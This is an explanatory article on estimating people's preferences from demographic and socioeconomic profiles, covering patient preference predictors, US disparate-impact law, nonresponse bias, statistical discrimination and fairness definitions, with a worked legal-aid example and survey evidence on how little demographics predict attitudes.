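# Predicting people's preferences from demographic and socioeconomic features: bias, fairness and auditing

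## Guessing what a person wants from who they are

Predicting preferences from demographic and socioeconomic features means using facts such as age, sex, race, education, income or address to estimate what someone would choose or favour if asked, when there is no record of their choice. Shops and pollsters routinely make such estimates. Researchers have also proposed using them for graver decisions, including whether to keep a patient alive.

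Suppose a 74-year-old woman is in a coma after a stroke, and her doctors must decide whether to keep her on a ventilator. She left no written wishes, and her only relative, a nephew abroad, doesn't know what she would have wanted. The hospital has her age, education and postcode. A model could compare her with survey respondents who share those features and who said whether they would want a ventilator in such a state. If 70% of them said no, the doctors would then have to decide how much weight to give that figure.

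In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) proposed using a computer to estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Their example was a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A clinician would enter his condition and characteristics and receive an estimate of whether he would want antibiotics. Later writers call such a tool a patient preference predictor. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) reported in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted one.

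### Why the answer is missing

When patients can no longer make decisions about their treatment, often nobody has asked them what they would want. Most people never write an advance directive, a document saying which treatments they would accept if they lost that ability. Even when someone has written one, it may not cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out. Shalowitz and colleagues doubted that any campaign could solve this problem, since no method will persuade everyone to complete a directive and no directive covers every clinical scenario.

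In other settings, people could answer but have not yet done so. Some online platforms invite citizens to vote on long lists of policy proposals, and few participants get through the whole list. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) identifies two persistent difficulties in inferring the remaining votes, which are sparse answers and "cold-start" participants, newcomers with little or no history. Commercial recommender systems have the same problem with newcomers. They normally rely on past behaviour, such as the purchases, clicks and prolonged gazes mentioned in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, and a new user has none. Other people skip the question or refuse the survey altogether.

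The reason a patient hasn't stated her wishes matters. Someone who has always refused to discuss dying with her doctor may well want something different at the end of life from someone who filled in the form the first time it was offered.

### How a model fills the gap

Researchers collect profiles and preferences from people who did answer, and fit a model that links the two. A profile is the set of group attributes in a person's file, including socioeconomic features (income, education, occupation, housing or address). Researchers then enter the profile of someone who did not answer, and the model returns a probability. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler, who formally set out the medical version in 2014, cited evidence linking treatment preferences to age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, location, education, occupation and religion.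 They suggested large surveys to record those traits along with people's attitudes, experiences and choices in hypothetical medical scenarios.

In symbols, let X be the profile and Y the preference. The model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of a preference given a profile, among people who answered. Applying it to everyone else requires an assumption:

P(Y | X, answered) = P(Y | X, did not answer)

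The assumption is that, among people with the same profile, respondents and nonrespondents hold each preference in the same proportions. The survey cannot confirm this, because the comparison requires the missing answers.

Predictions can also be skewed by who supplied the data. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes an imaginary AI assistant for scientists who review each other's papers. If its designers gather most of their training data from reviewers who write long, prompt reports, the data will include too few junior researchers, non-native English speakers and people caring for relatives, and the assistant will serve senior academics best. Similarly, if hardly anyone from the comatose woman's neighbourhood took part in a health survey, the estimate of her preferences would be based on people who live quite differently.

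Even a perfect survey of a group cannot predict every member's preferences. Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a patient who was a highly educated Native American man over 50, and a finding that 90% of such men would refuse antibiotics in his condition. They called this strong evidence of what he would want, but accepted that members of any group, however narrowly defined, will sometimes want different things, so doctors relying on the estimate will sometimes be wrong. A model given only those demographic features would make the same prediction for all of these men, including the 10% who would not refuse.

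A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can guess what a person wants without a purpose-built survey. A user describes the person in the prompt, and the output reflects associations in the model's training text. *ExpertIVS* (2026) used language models to simulate individual respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. It concluded that when direct evidence of a person's values is lacking, demographic attributes act as priors, which are starting estimates that should be revised in light of better evidence.

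Designers can choose whether to use the starting estimate at all. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) models a recommendation platform mathematically and compares "group-aware" policies, which consider a new user's demographic groups before recommending anything, with "group-blind" policies, which ignore them. The model also includes a universal group to which everyone belongs, which lets a group-aware policy do as well as a group-blind one when ignoring demographics works best. However, this result requires the system to recognize when to disregard a user's demographic profile, and real systems may not be able to do so.

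### Preference, behaviour and group membership

A court that wants to know whether a defendant will flee is predicting behaviour, not what the defendant would like. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) call this kind of choice a screening decision, in which someone selects people from a pool according to a predicted outcome, such as flight risk, job performance or loan repayment. Decisions based on predicted reoffending also fit this definition. The inputs may look just like those in the coma case, but the predictions are checked differently. We can check a behavioural prediction by waiting to see what happens, unless the decision itself prevents the outcome, whereas we check a predicted preference by asking the person. An unconscious patient can't answer, so most studies of treatment wishes put hypothetical scenarios to people who are well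 enough to reply.

People's behaviour reveals something about their preferences, but less than it seems to. The Stanford chapter describes an "inversion problem": what people do depends on their circumstances as well as on what they want or know. In its example, one reviewer writes 800 words per report and another writes 400. The first is a professor with a light teaching load, and the second is a postdoctoral researcher working at midnight after a 60-hour week. The shorter reports may be just as expert. Income is another such circumstance. A man who takes the bus every day may prefer the bus, or he may be unable to afford a car, and a model given only his journeys cannot distinguish the two.

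*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested whether sociodemographic attributes help a language model predict the next place a person will visit. Adding them changed the top-ranked place in 27.9% of cases, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers withheld the person's movement history to give the profile its best chance to help, the top guess was right 2.6% of the time without the attributes and 2.4% with them. Substituting another person's profile cut accuracy from 20.4% to 15.0%. These results show that a profile can substantially change a model's answers without improving them, though demographics may still help predict preferences, which the study didn't test.

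A preference also differs from what is good for someone. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* observes that often no option is medically superior, so doctors have no best treatment to default to and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Some relatives do not base the decision on the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Five said they would not use a predictor because they decided by the patient's best interests.

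The remaining task is predicting group membership, for instance guessing a person's race from a surname and an address. Race is a protected attribute, meaning the law restricts treating people differently because of it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a US federal rule on credit, also protects colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and one socioeconomic fact, income from public assistance. Predicting preferences from groups and predicting groups from preferences are separate problems, and doing well at one is little evidence of doing well at the other. In *ExpertIVS*, simulated respondents had to reconstruct demographic facts from descriptions of values alone, and their average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the UK. Country was the easiest attribute to recover.

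Much of the confusion here comes from the word "proxy", which means a feature that stands in for something unrecorded. In the coma case, a postcode is a proxy for a preference, because people in some places may lean towards or away from intensive treatment. Where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, it is also a proxy for race. A postcode can be a proxy for both in the same model, whether or not the model's builders intended it.

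The data may lack a person's preference or their protected attributes, and the two gaps cause different problems. The hospital knows the woman's sex and age but not her preference, which makes the decision harder. A lender may know from the application form exactly what loan a customer wants but have no record of the customer's race, which makes it harder to check whether its decisions treat groups alike. Auditors sometimes fill that gap by guessing the protected attribute. Some of those who commented on the credit rule asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may use such "proxy analysis" to test their own compliance. When both the preference and the attribute are missing, auditors use an estimate of the attribute to check decisions based on an estimate of the preference.

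### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two concepts for unequal decisions. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Kleinberg and colleagues give the blunt example of a rule that "no women may apply". Disparate impact means that a rule burdens one group more than another without mentioning the attribute. Their example is a police department that requires recruits to run at a certain speed. If the test excludes far more women than men, the department has to show that the test is strongly connected to the job.

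A true statistic about a group does not excuse disparate treatment. An employer may not penalise women on the grounds that women leave the workforce more often than men, even if the evidence for this is convincing. A model that uses sex to predict what someone wants relies on the same kind of inference, from a fact about a group to a decision about one of its members, so making the model more accurate would not remove the objection.

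Deleting the attribute does not always remove bias either. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers whose racial bias leads them to write weaker recommendation letters for some applicants. An admissions algorithm can correct for this only if it has access to race, because otherwise it cannot detect that students from one group earn better college grades than their letters suggest. The CFPB's rule, by contrast, warns that liability for disparate impact may push lenders to consider protected characteristics simply to avoid being sued.

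A CFPB rule published in April 2026 provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not support claims based on effects alone, known as disparate impact claims. The rule still forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics when they intend to favour or disfavour a group. Using postcodes that keep out Black borrowers is therefore unlawful under the rule only if the lender intends that result. In June the Justice Department declared the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. In July the Education Department dropped the disparate impact standard, which had mattered most for school discipline, according to *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026).

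Disparate impact still has a place in law. The employment opinion did not amend the underlying statute or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit against the credit rule, filed on 29 October for the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. An auditor can measure a disparity regardless of its legal status.

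### Where the guesses are made

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a prototype for predicting what hospital patients want. Its simplest version used only demographic data from a Swiss survey. Trial lawyers choosing a jury use people's backgrounds to guess which side they will favour. Courts and police forces use personal and neighbourhood data mainly to predict behaviour, such as a missed hearing or a new offence. Chat assistants can adjust their answers to the age, sex or nationality a user has revealed. In synthetic surveys, a language model answers in place of human respondents. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, builds demographic groups to suit each question and generates a spread of answers for each group.

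*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* restates critics' argument that treatment should follow the patient's own values, and that predicting her wishes from correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status threatens her autonomy. But someone has to decide for a patient in a coma, and a doctor who has never met her will also be guessing, perhaps from the same facts and with no record of how often such guesses are wrong. Of 26 people interviewed about deciding for others, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, though the interviews also raised concerns that it might be biased against minority groups or be used as a pretext for denying expensive care.

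*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that an inferred preference must not replace a patient's current account when the patient can take part. Most uses of inferred preferences fall between this case and that of a person who cannot speak for themselves. The person could be asked, but asking takes time or money, and a profile is already on file. When does a guess based on group membership serve the person, and when does it replace their preferences with the group's?

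## What group averages can and cannot say about one person

A hypothetical legal-aid office represents tenants in disputes with their landlords. Each case can go to mediation or to a hearing before a judge. Clients differ in which they prefer, but the office doesn't have enough staff to ask them. Half the clients belong to group A, where 60% would choose mediation, and half to group B, where 40% would. These invented numbers are enough to calculate how much one can learn about a single client from a group average.

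### The best guess and what it leaves over

Let Y be 1 if a client prefers mediation and 0 if she prefers a hearing. Her profile X contains only her group, A or B. The group average E[Y | X] equals the group's base rate, the share of its members who prefer mediation. It is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

Suppose the office writes down a number for each client and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between that number and the truth. No number computed from X beats the group average. For any guess m(X), the expected penalty splits in two:

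E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − m(X))²]

The office's choice of m affects only the last term, which is zero when m(X) is the group average. *Making Regression Make Sense*, an econometrics textbook chapter, proves this. It also proves, more generally, that any outcome divides into a part the profile explains and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with anything calculated from the profile, so no formula can predict the leftover part from the same X.

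The law of total variance gives the size of each piece:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here Var(E[Y | X]) is the variance between groups and E[Var(Y | X)] is the average variance within them. Half of all clients want mediation, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The group label therefore accounts for 4% of the variation in what clients want, and the other 96% is among people in the same group.

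The same label raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 60%, which sounds much better than 4%. Both figures are correct, so it is worth checking which one an advocate or critic of such a model is quoting.

The predictions also vary far less than the clients' real wishes. Every prediction is either 0.4 or 0.6, and their variance is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the real wishes. This is called homogenisation, which means that predictions for different members of a group lie closer together than the members' real answers do. It happens here even though the office knows both group averages exactly.

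Adding attributes to a profile can shift variance from within groups to between groups, and surveys can show how much of the variance in real preferences lies between groups. But each added attribute multiplies the number of averages to estimate. Ten attributes with three levels each make 59,049 possible profiles, and a survey of 5,000 people would leave most of them empty. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) describes the same difficulty with training a separate model for every combination of race, sex and age, since each combination may have so few people that its model overfits.

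### How a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap

The office has to pick one option for each client, and it will satisfy the most people by choosing what the majority of that client's group wants. All of A then goes to mediation and all of B goes to a hearing, so a 20-point difference in how many clients want mediation becomes a 100-point difference in how many are sent to it. In each group, 60% of clients get what they want.

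Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more extreme case. A company's recruiters hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The company then trains a model on those decisions and hires anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%. It now hires every man and no woman. Of the 100-point gap, 2 points come from the recruiters' decisions and 98 from the cut-off.

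To separate the two sources, Plecko and Bareinboim define a "margin complement", the final decision (1 or 0) minus the score that produced it. For the office's clients it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in group A and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 in group B. The difference is 0.8, so the cut-off created 80 points of the 100-point gap. They also prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the best possible score has exactly the same disparities as the real outcome. An auditor who examined only the office's scores would find them perfectly accurate as group averages and would miss most of the gap in decisions.

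A cut-off can also hide a difference. If 90% of A and 60% of B wanted mediation, the office would send everyone to mediation. It would treat both groups the same, but its choice would be wrong for 10% of A and 40% of B. Plecko and Bareinboim call the shrinking of a gap "bias amelioration", but that term may not suit a case where the choice is wrong for so many of B.

The office could keep the treatment gap at 20 points by sending a random 60% of A and a random 40% of B to mediation. But then only 52% of clients would get what they want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is barely better than tossing a coin. If the office knows only each client's group, it has to trade accuracy against exaggerating the difference between the groups.

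### Dropping the label and keeping the postcode

Now suppose the office deletes the group label and uses postcodes instead. 80% of A and 20% of B live in the north of the city, and everyone else lives in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners want the same things, so an address helps predict what a person wants only because it is evidence of their group.

In the north, 56% of clients want mediation (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), and in the south 44% do. The office sends northerners to mediation and southerners to hearings, so 80% of group A and 20% of group B go to mediation, a gap of 60 points, and 56% of clients get what they want. Deleting the label has made the guesses less accurate, and the gap is still three times the 20-point gap between the groups' wishes.

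| How the office decides | A sent to mediation | B sent to mediation | Gap | Clients who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks each client | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100% |
| Group label | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |
| Postcode | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 56% |
| Lots drawn within each group | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 52% |

The postcode scores average 53.6% for group A and 46.4% for group B. This gap of about 7 points understates the real difference between the groups, but decisions based on the scores greatly overstate it.

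Comparing accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because the error rate is 44% in both groups, but the more common error differs between them. Out of every 100 clients in A, 32 want a hearing and get mediation, while 12 want mediation and get a hearing. In B those two numbers are swapped. The office therefore denies a hearing to 80% of the A clients who want one (32 of 40) and to 20% of the B clients who want one (12 of 60). If only a judge can order a landlord to make repairs, group A has good reason to complain, even though the system is equally accurate for both groups. To find this disparity, an auditor has to compare people who want the same thing, which requires knowing what at least some of them want.

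### When people's wishes affect whether they answer

So far the office has known the true averages. In practice it would have to estimate them, perhaps with a questionnaire. Suppose it sends one to 100 clients from group A, of whom 60 want mediation and 40 want a hearing. Suppose also that people who would rather settle quietly tend to ignore questionnaires, so only a quarter of those who want mediation reply, compared with three quarters of those who want a hearing. The office gets 15 replies in favour of mediation and 30 in favour of a hearing. It would therefore estimate support for mediation at 33%, when the true figure is 60%.

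Whether an analyst can repair such data depends on why the answers are missing. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, set out the standard definitions:

- Data are **missing completely at random** if the gaps have nothing to do with anyone's characteristics or answers, as when people skip a question by accident.
- Data are **missing at random** if the gaps depend only on things the researcher has recorded. Young people may refuse a political poll more often than old people, for example, but within each age group those who refuse have the same views as those who answer. The researcher can then correct the result by giving young respondents more weight.
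- Data are **missing not at random** if the gaps depend on the unrecorded information itself, even among people with the same profile. An example is a question that people with weak opinions tend to skip.

Any model that applies respondents' preferences to nonrespondents with the same profile assumes that the data are missing at random. The office's data violate this assumption, and weighting by group changes nothing because all 100 clients have the same label. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain that a statistical test can rule out "missing completely at random", but no test on the data can distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random".

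Filling in missing answers can make an estimate worse. One common method replaces each missing value with the most frequent answer. Using this method, the office would record all 55 clients who did not answer as wanting a hearing, and its estimate of support for mediation would fall from 33% to 15%.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. If the office surveyed 10,000 clients from group A and the same proportions replied, it would have 4,500 answers and the same 33%. The conventional margin of error would shrink from about 14 points to 1.4, so the office would be much more confident in the wrong number. An identity published by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in 2018 shows why:

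error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering and wanting mediation, f is the fraction of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the wishes. For the office this gives −0.49 × 1.11 × 0.49, or about −0.27, which is the 27-point shortfall. A bigger mailing with the same response pattern changes none of the three factors. By Meng's formula, the office's 45 replies and its 4,500 replies are each about as informative as three replies from a random sample.

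Real surveys have much smaller correlations, but they also reach a much smaller fraction of the population, which makes the middle factor large. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. The matched sample still underestimated Donald Trump's vote, with a typical error of 11 to 13 points across states, depending on how Chooi handled turnout. The correlation that produced this error was between −0.003 and −0.0044. In Texas, 4,222 respondents were only as informative as 19 randomly chosen ones, and in Wyoming 88 were as informative as 17. These figures include respondents who never voted, so some of the loss reflects turnout rather than Trump voters' reluctance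 to take part. Even so, the study is good evidence that a sample can match the population's demographics and still misrepresent its preferences.

Vaccination surveys had the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that very large surveys overestimated uptake by more than ten percentage points despite steps to reduce selection bias. One, run through Facebook, was the largest public health survey ever conducted in the United States. The organizers of a rival poll collected only about 1,000 responses per wave but worked harder to recruit a representative sample. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that a small probability survey produced a less biased estimate than the Facebook survey.

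The same paper suggests that comparisons between groups may be accurate even when the overall rates are not. Suppose that people in B respond to the office's survey in the same way as people in A, so that 10 of the 40 who want mediation reply, as do 45 of the 60 who want a hearing. The data then show 33% support in A and 18% in B. Both figures are far too low, but A's is still higher. If only A's mediation supporters are reluctant to reply, however, and B's clients answer regardless of their wishes, the data show 33% in A and 40% in B, which reverses the order. Even a correct ranking may not help anyone, because with estimates of 33% and 18% the office would send every client to a hearing.

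An estimate can account for the people who did not answer. The office knows that 15 of the 100 clients want mediation and that 55 did not answer, so the true share must lie between 15% and 70%. Chooi cites work by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski that allows for nonrespondents' views in a similar way, which raised one poll's reported error from about 3% to about 49%. Chooi also tried correcting the 2024 figures with the average correlation from 2016, which cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. That worked because the bias was similar in both years and because the 2016 election had revealed how people voted. Most preferences are never revealed by a vote. The office could do something comparable by telephoning a few randomly chosen nonrespondents until they answered, but a hospital cannot do this with unconscious patients.

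### Statistical discrimination

Since the early 1970s, economists have studied the use of group averages to judge individuals, mostly in hiring. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, distinguishes two traditional explanations for why employers treat equally productive workers differently. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes a group. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but cannot observe it, so uses group membership to estimate it.

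Edmund Phelps's 1972 model shows how the clue works. An employer sees a noisy signal of a worker's productivity, such as a test score θ, and knows the average μ of the worker's group. The best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × θ + (1 − w) × μ

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the signal becomes more reliable. It is 0 if the test is useless, so every worker's estimate is their group's average, and 1 if the test is perfect, so the group average doesn't affect the estimate. For values in between, two people with the same score receive different estimates if their groups have different averages.

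The legal-aid office can use the same logic if its receptionist notes which option each client seemed to lean towards. If her notes are right 80% of the time, a client from A with a note saying "mediation" has an 86% chance of wanting it, and a client from B with the same note has a 73% chance. Both figures are above half, so both clients go to mediation. The office follows the note every time, so the label no longer changes any decision. 80% of clients get what they want, and the treatment gap falls to 12 points. If the notes were right only 55% of the time, the office would follow the label instead in every case. The switch comes at 60%, where a note becomes more reliable than the base rate, so a fairly crude piece of evidence about the individual is enough to make this group average redundant.

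A signal can also be less accurate for one group than for another. If two groups are equally productive on average but a test is noisier for one of them, employers will underrate that group's high scorers and overrate its low scorers. In Phelps's model these mistakes balance out, and both groups earn the same on average. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain argued in 1977 that this was not economic discrimination, and that a group suffers as a whole when pay does not rise in a straight line with estimated productivity. The office's cut-off at one half is an extreme departure from a straight line.

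In Kenneth Arrow's version, the employer's belief produces the group difference. In a later model of this kind, by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, two groups are equally able to acquire a skill by investing in training. If firms expect few workers in one group to have the skill, they give less credit to that group's good test results. Its members then have less reason to train, so fewer of them do, and the firms turn out to be right. The same could plausibly happen with preferences. If the office never offers mediation to group B, people in that group will know nobody who has tried it, and a later survey may find that they really do prefer hearings. The prediction would be accurate, but partly because the office had been acting on it.

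Phelps and Arrow both assumed that employers' beliefs were correct. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination and found that only 6.7% examined whether beliefs were accurate. They then ran an experiment in which "employers" saw 20 profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The employers' earnings depended on how many questions the worker had answered correctly. Americans received lower offers than Indians, although Americans had, if anything, done slightly better. In a standard analysis, this would have looked like dislike of Americans. But when asked, employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and after seeing the true averages they adjusted their offers accordingly. The setting is artificial, but the experiment shows how easily an observer can mistake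 a factual error for prejudice.

People can form mistaken beliefs from true information. The employers' error, for instance, might come from an exaggerated stereotype. Bohren and colleagues give the example of believing that most people in Florida are old, when the state only has more old people than elsewhere. In *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, participants chose to see information about top performers even though it made their beliefs about the groups less accurate.

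The office's biased survey would have the same effect. Believing that only 18% of group B wants mediation, the office would send a B client to a hearing even when the receptionist had noted "mediation", because it would put her chance of wanting mediation at 47% when the true figure is 73%. If the notes were right 90% of the time, they would outweigh the mistaken belief. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect for wages in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*. Better information about individuals helps employers match workers to tasks and reduces the influence of false beliefs about groups. Correcting those beliefs raises the pay of groups that employers had underrated and lowers the pay of groups they had overrated, so better information does not narrow every pay gap.

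Experience does not reliably correct mistaken beliefs either. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows that if firms hire only from the majority, they gather no data on the minority, and an unjustified low opinion of it can last indefinitely. Onuchic describes a related model in which the outcome depends on whether firms notice successes or failures. When they notice successes, as in research, a small initial disadvantage tends to disappear, because a firm that sees no success from its first choice soon tries someone else. When they notice only failures, as with pilots or night guards, the first choice keeps the job until something goes wrong, and the other candidate may never get a chance. An office that learns about its guesses only through complaints is like a firm that notices only failures.

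Judges in Chile seem to have used group membership to fill in missing information about defendants. Domínguez, Grau and Vergara (2022), in *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System*, found that judges were 8.6 percentage points less likely to release immigrants before trial than comparable Chileans. Judges cannot see criminal records from other countries. The gap was 1.9 points among defendants with a previous prosecution in Chile and 13.2 among those without one, which suggests that judges assumed immigrants with clean Chilean records had committed crimes elsewhere. Yet released immigrants were less likely than released Chileans to reoffend or miss court. The researchers concluded that accurate beliefs could not explain the pattern, though they could not separate false stereotypes from dislike.

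There is also a practical objection to using group membership, even when the averages are correct. *When Less Is More* reports that small inconsistencies in how people apply group information can make their predictions less accurate than if they had ignored it. In the office example, where the receptionist's notes are right 80% of the time, the best possible use of the label changes no decisions, so any decision it does change is more likely to be a mistake. Pett points out in *Discrimination Isn't Just Unethical, It's Inefficient* that software would remove this inconsistency. That weakens the objection for automated systems, but it does not correct biased data.

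### Fairness when people want different things

If the office asked every client and followed their wishes, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would go to mediation. A rule requiring equal shares would forbid this, even though every client would be satisfied. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) proposes a definition of fairness meant to avoid this result.

*Individual fairness* and *envy-freeness* are two existing definitions of fairness. Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. If d(i, j) measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the decision, and D measures how much their chances of each outcome differ, then D must not exceed d. Envy-freeness requires that nobody prefers someone else's outcome to their own.

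Kim and colleagues give the example of a university careers fair. Three students have similar grades but different favourite employers. Individual fairness requires the university to give them similar chances of meeting each employer, so it cannot simply match each student with their favourite. Envy-freeness allows this. But if a fourth student with much lower grades wants the same interview as one of the three and the university turns him down, he will envy the student who gets it, and the decision is unfair under this definition.

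Preference-informed individual fairness is less strict than either. It requires that, for every other person j, person i likes her actual outcome at least as much as some alternative that would have been similar enough to j's outcome to satisfy individual fairness. So people must get roughly what similar people get, or something they like at least as well. All three students can have their favourites, and the university may turn down the fourth because his grades are different.

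If all the office's cases are alike, individual fairness requires it to give every client the same chance of mediation, and half the clients get what they want whatever that chance is. The preference-informed definition allows the office to give every client what they want. Kim and colleagues prove that this advantage can grow in proportion to the number of options. They also give a version for groups, which allows unequal shares if every member of the protected group likes their outcome at least as much as the one they would have had under some equal-shares rule.

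The definition relies on assumptions that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It takes the available options as given, even if they were designed with the majority in mind. It also treats a departure from equal treatment as fair whenever the people affected prefer it, although some areas of law may require equal treatment regardless. Finally, it assumes that the decision-maker knows what people want, and Kim and colleagues warn that estimating preferences may introduce further bias, for example if the estimates are less accurate for a minority.

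That warning should probably be stronger. Suppose the office estimates each client's preference from the group label, records the estimate, and checks its decisions against those records. It records that everyone in A wants mediation and everyone in B wants a hearing, and gives them those options. The office passes the test perfectly, while 40% of each group gets the option they would have refused. The estimates are equally accurate for both groups, so the failure doesn't depend on the minority having worse data. An advertising platform could go wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues discuss a parent who is qualified for a technology job but would rather see adverts for toys, and their definition allows the platform to show her those instead. If the platform has only guessed her interests from her age and sex, it can hide the job from her and count the result as fair.

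Some researchers use "preference" differently. They say a group prefers the model that makes the fewest mistakes about its members, without asking those members what outcome they want. Cai and colleagues trace this approach to work by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and others in 2017 and by Berk Ustun and others in 2019. The approach trains a separate model for each group and sets two conditions. Under "rationality", a group's own model must make no more errors for that group than a single model trained on everyone. Under "envy-freeness", it must make no more errors for that group than any other group's model would.

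The office's label rule meets both. "Always mediation" is wrong for 40% of clients in A, and B's rule would be wrong for 60% of them. A single answer for everybody would be wrong for either 40% or 60% of clients in A, so it could not do better than A's own rule. The figures for B are the same. The standard compares error rates and does not limit the gap in treatment, so a rule that sends all of one group to mediation and none of the other counts as fair under it.

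Earlier methods of this kind required each person's race, sex or other protected attribute. Cai and colleagues removed that requirement with a system that learns to sort people into groups using whatever features are available, and trains a separate model for each group. It adjusts the sorting and the models together so that each group's model suits that group better than the alternatives. In their experiments it outperformed methods that had access to the protected attributes, which makes sense if race and sex are not the most useful ways to divide people for a particular prediction.

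But the groups such a system finds may not be the ones the law protects. Given only postcodes, it could divide the office's clients into north and south. Each half would have an error rate of 44% under its own rule and 56% under the other half's. A single answer for everyone would be wrong for 44% of one half and 56% of the other, so both conditions hold. The 60-point gap between A and B would remain, and measuring it would require recording clients' groups or guessing them, with guesses adding errors of their own.

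## How much surveys show demographics reveal about preferences

In the invented legal-aid office, a client's group accounted for 4% of the variation in what clients wanted. Real survey data give a similar figure. Interviewers for the European Social Survey asked random samples of residents across Europe and in Israel the same questions. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used answers from 30 countries to 42 of those questions, on subjects such as immigration, trust in the police, gay rights and happiness. Wang measured how well a person's age, gender, years of education, household income and self-placement on a left-right political scale predicted their answers.

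On the median question, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, so the prediction accounted for about 4% of the variance (the square of the correlation). For half of the questions, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.26. Wang first removed differences between countries, so these figures describe how well the five facts distinguish people who live in the same country.

Such numbers are easier to judge as guesses. Suppose someone has to guess whether a person's answer falls in the upper or lower half of the answers from their country. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. If answers and predictions roughly follow bell curves, the five facts do this well:

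| Question | Correlation | Share of variance | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 42 questions | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |
| Interest in politics | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |
| Own health | 0.42 | 18% | 64% |
| Feeling about household income | 0.47 | 22% | 66% |

The five facts best predicted answers to the three questions named in the table, none of which is about what a person would choose or favour. Someone who reports poor health is describing their circumstances, and household income unsurprisingly predicts how people feel about it.

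Even the 4% is a generous estimate of how much demographics reveal, because the calculation includes a person's position on a left-right scale, which is an attitude. That position probably accounts for much of the correlation on questions about immigration or gay rights, where using it means predicting one political opinion from another. Dropping it could only lower the correlation or leave it unchanged.

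However, Wang's method adds up the separate effects of five facts, so it would miss, for example, an effect of education that appears only among the young. It also leaves out religion, ethnicity and occupation. And answers to a single survey question are noisy, because people misread questions or answer differently on another day. If half of the variation in answers were noise, the five facts would still account for only about 9% of the variation in people's settled views, twice their share of the variation in answers.

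Wang mainly wanted to find out whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. Wang gave two models 20 facts about each respondent, including the five above, and had them answer as that person. The better model's answers had an average correlation of 0.027 with the real ones, which would improve on a coin toss by about one guess in a hundred. On feelings about household income, its correlation was negative. The results were poor partly because most prompts gave the answer scale as numbers without labels. On a set of 22 questions, naming the ends of the scale in words raised the median correlation from 0.010 to 0.079. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the best current systems, but the 0.21 does not depend on any language model.

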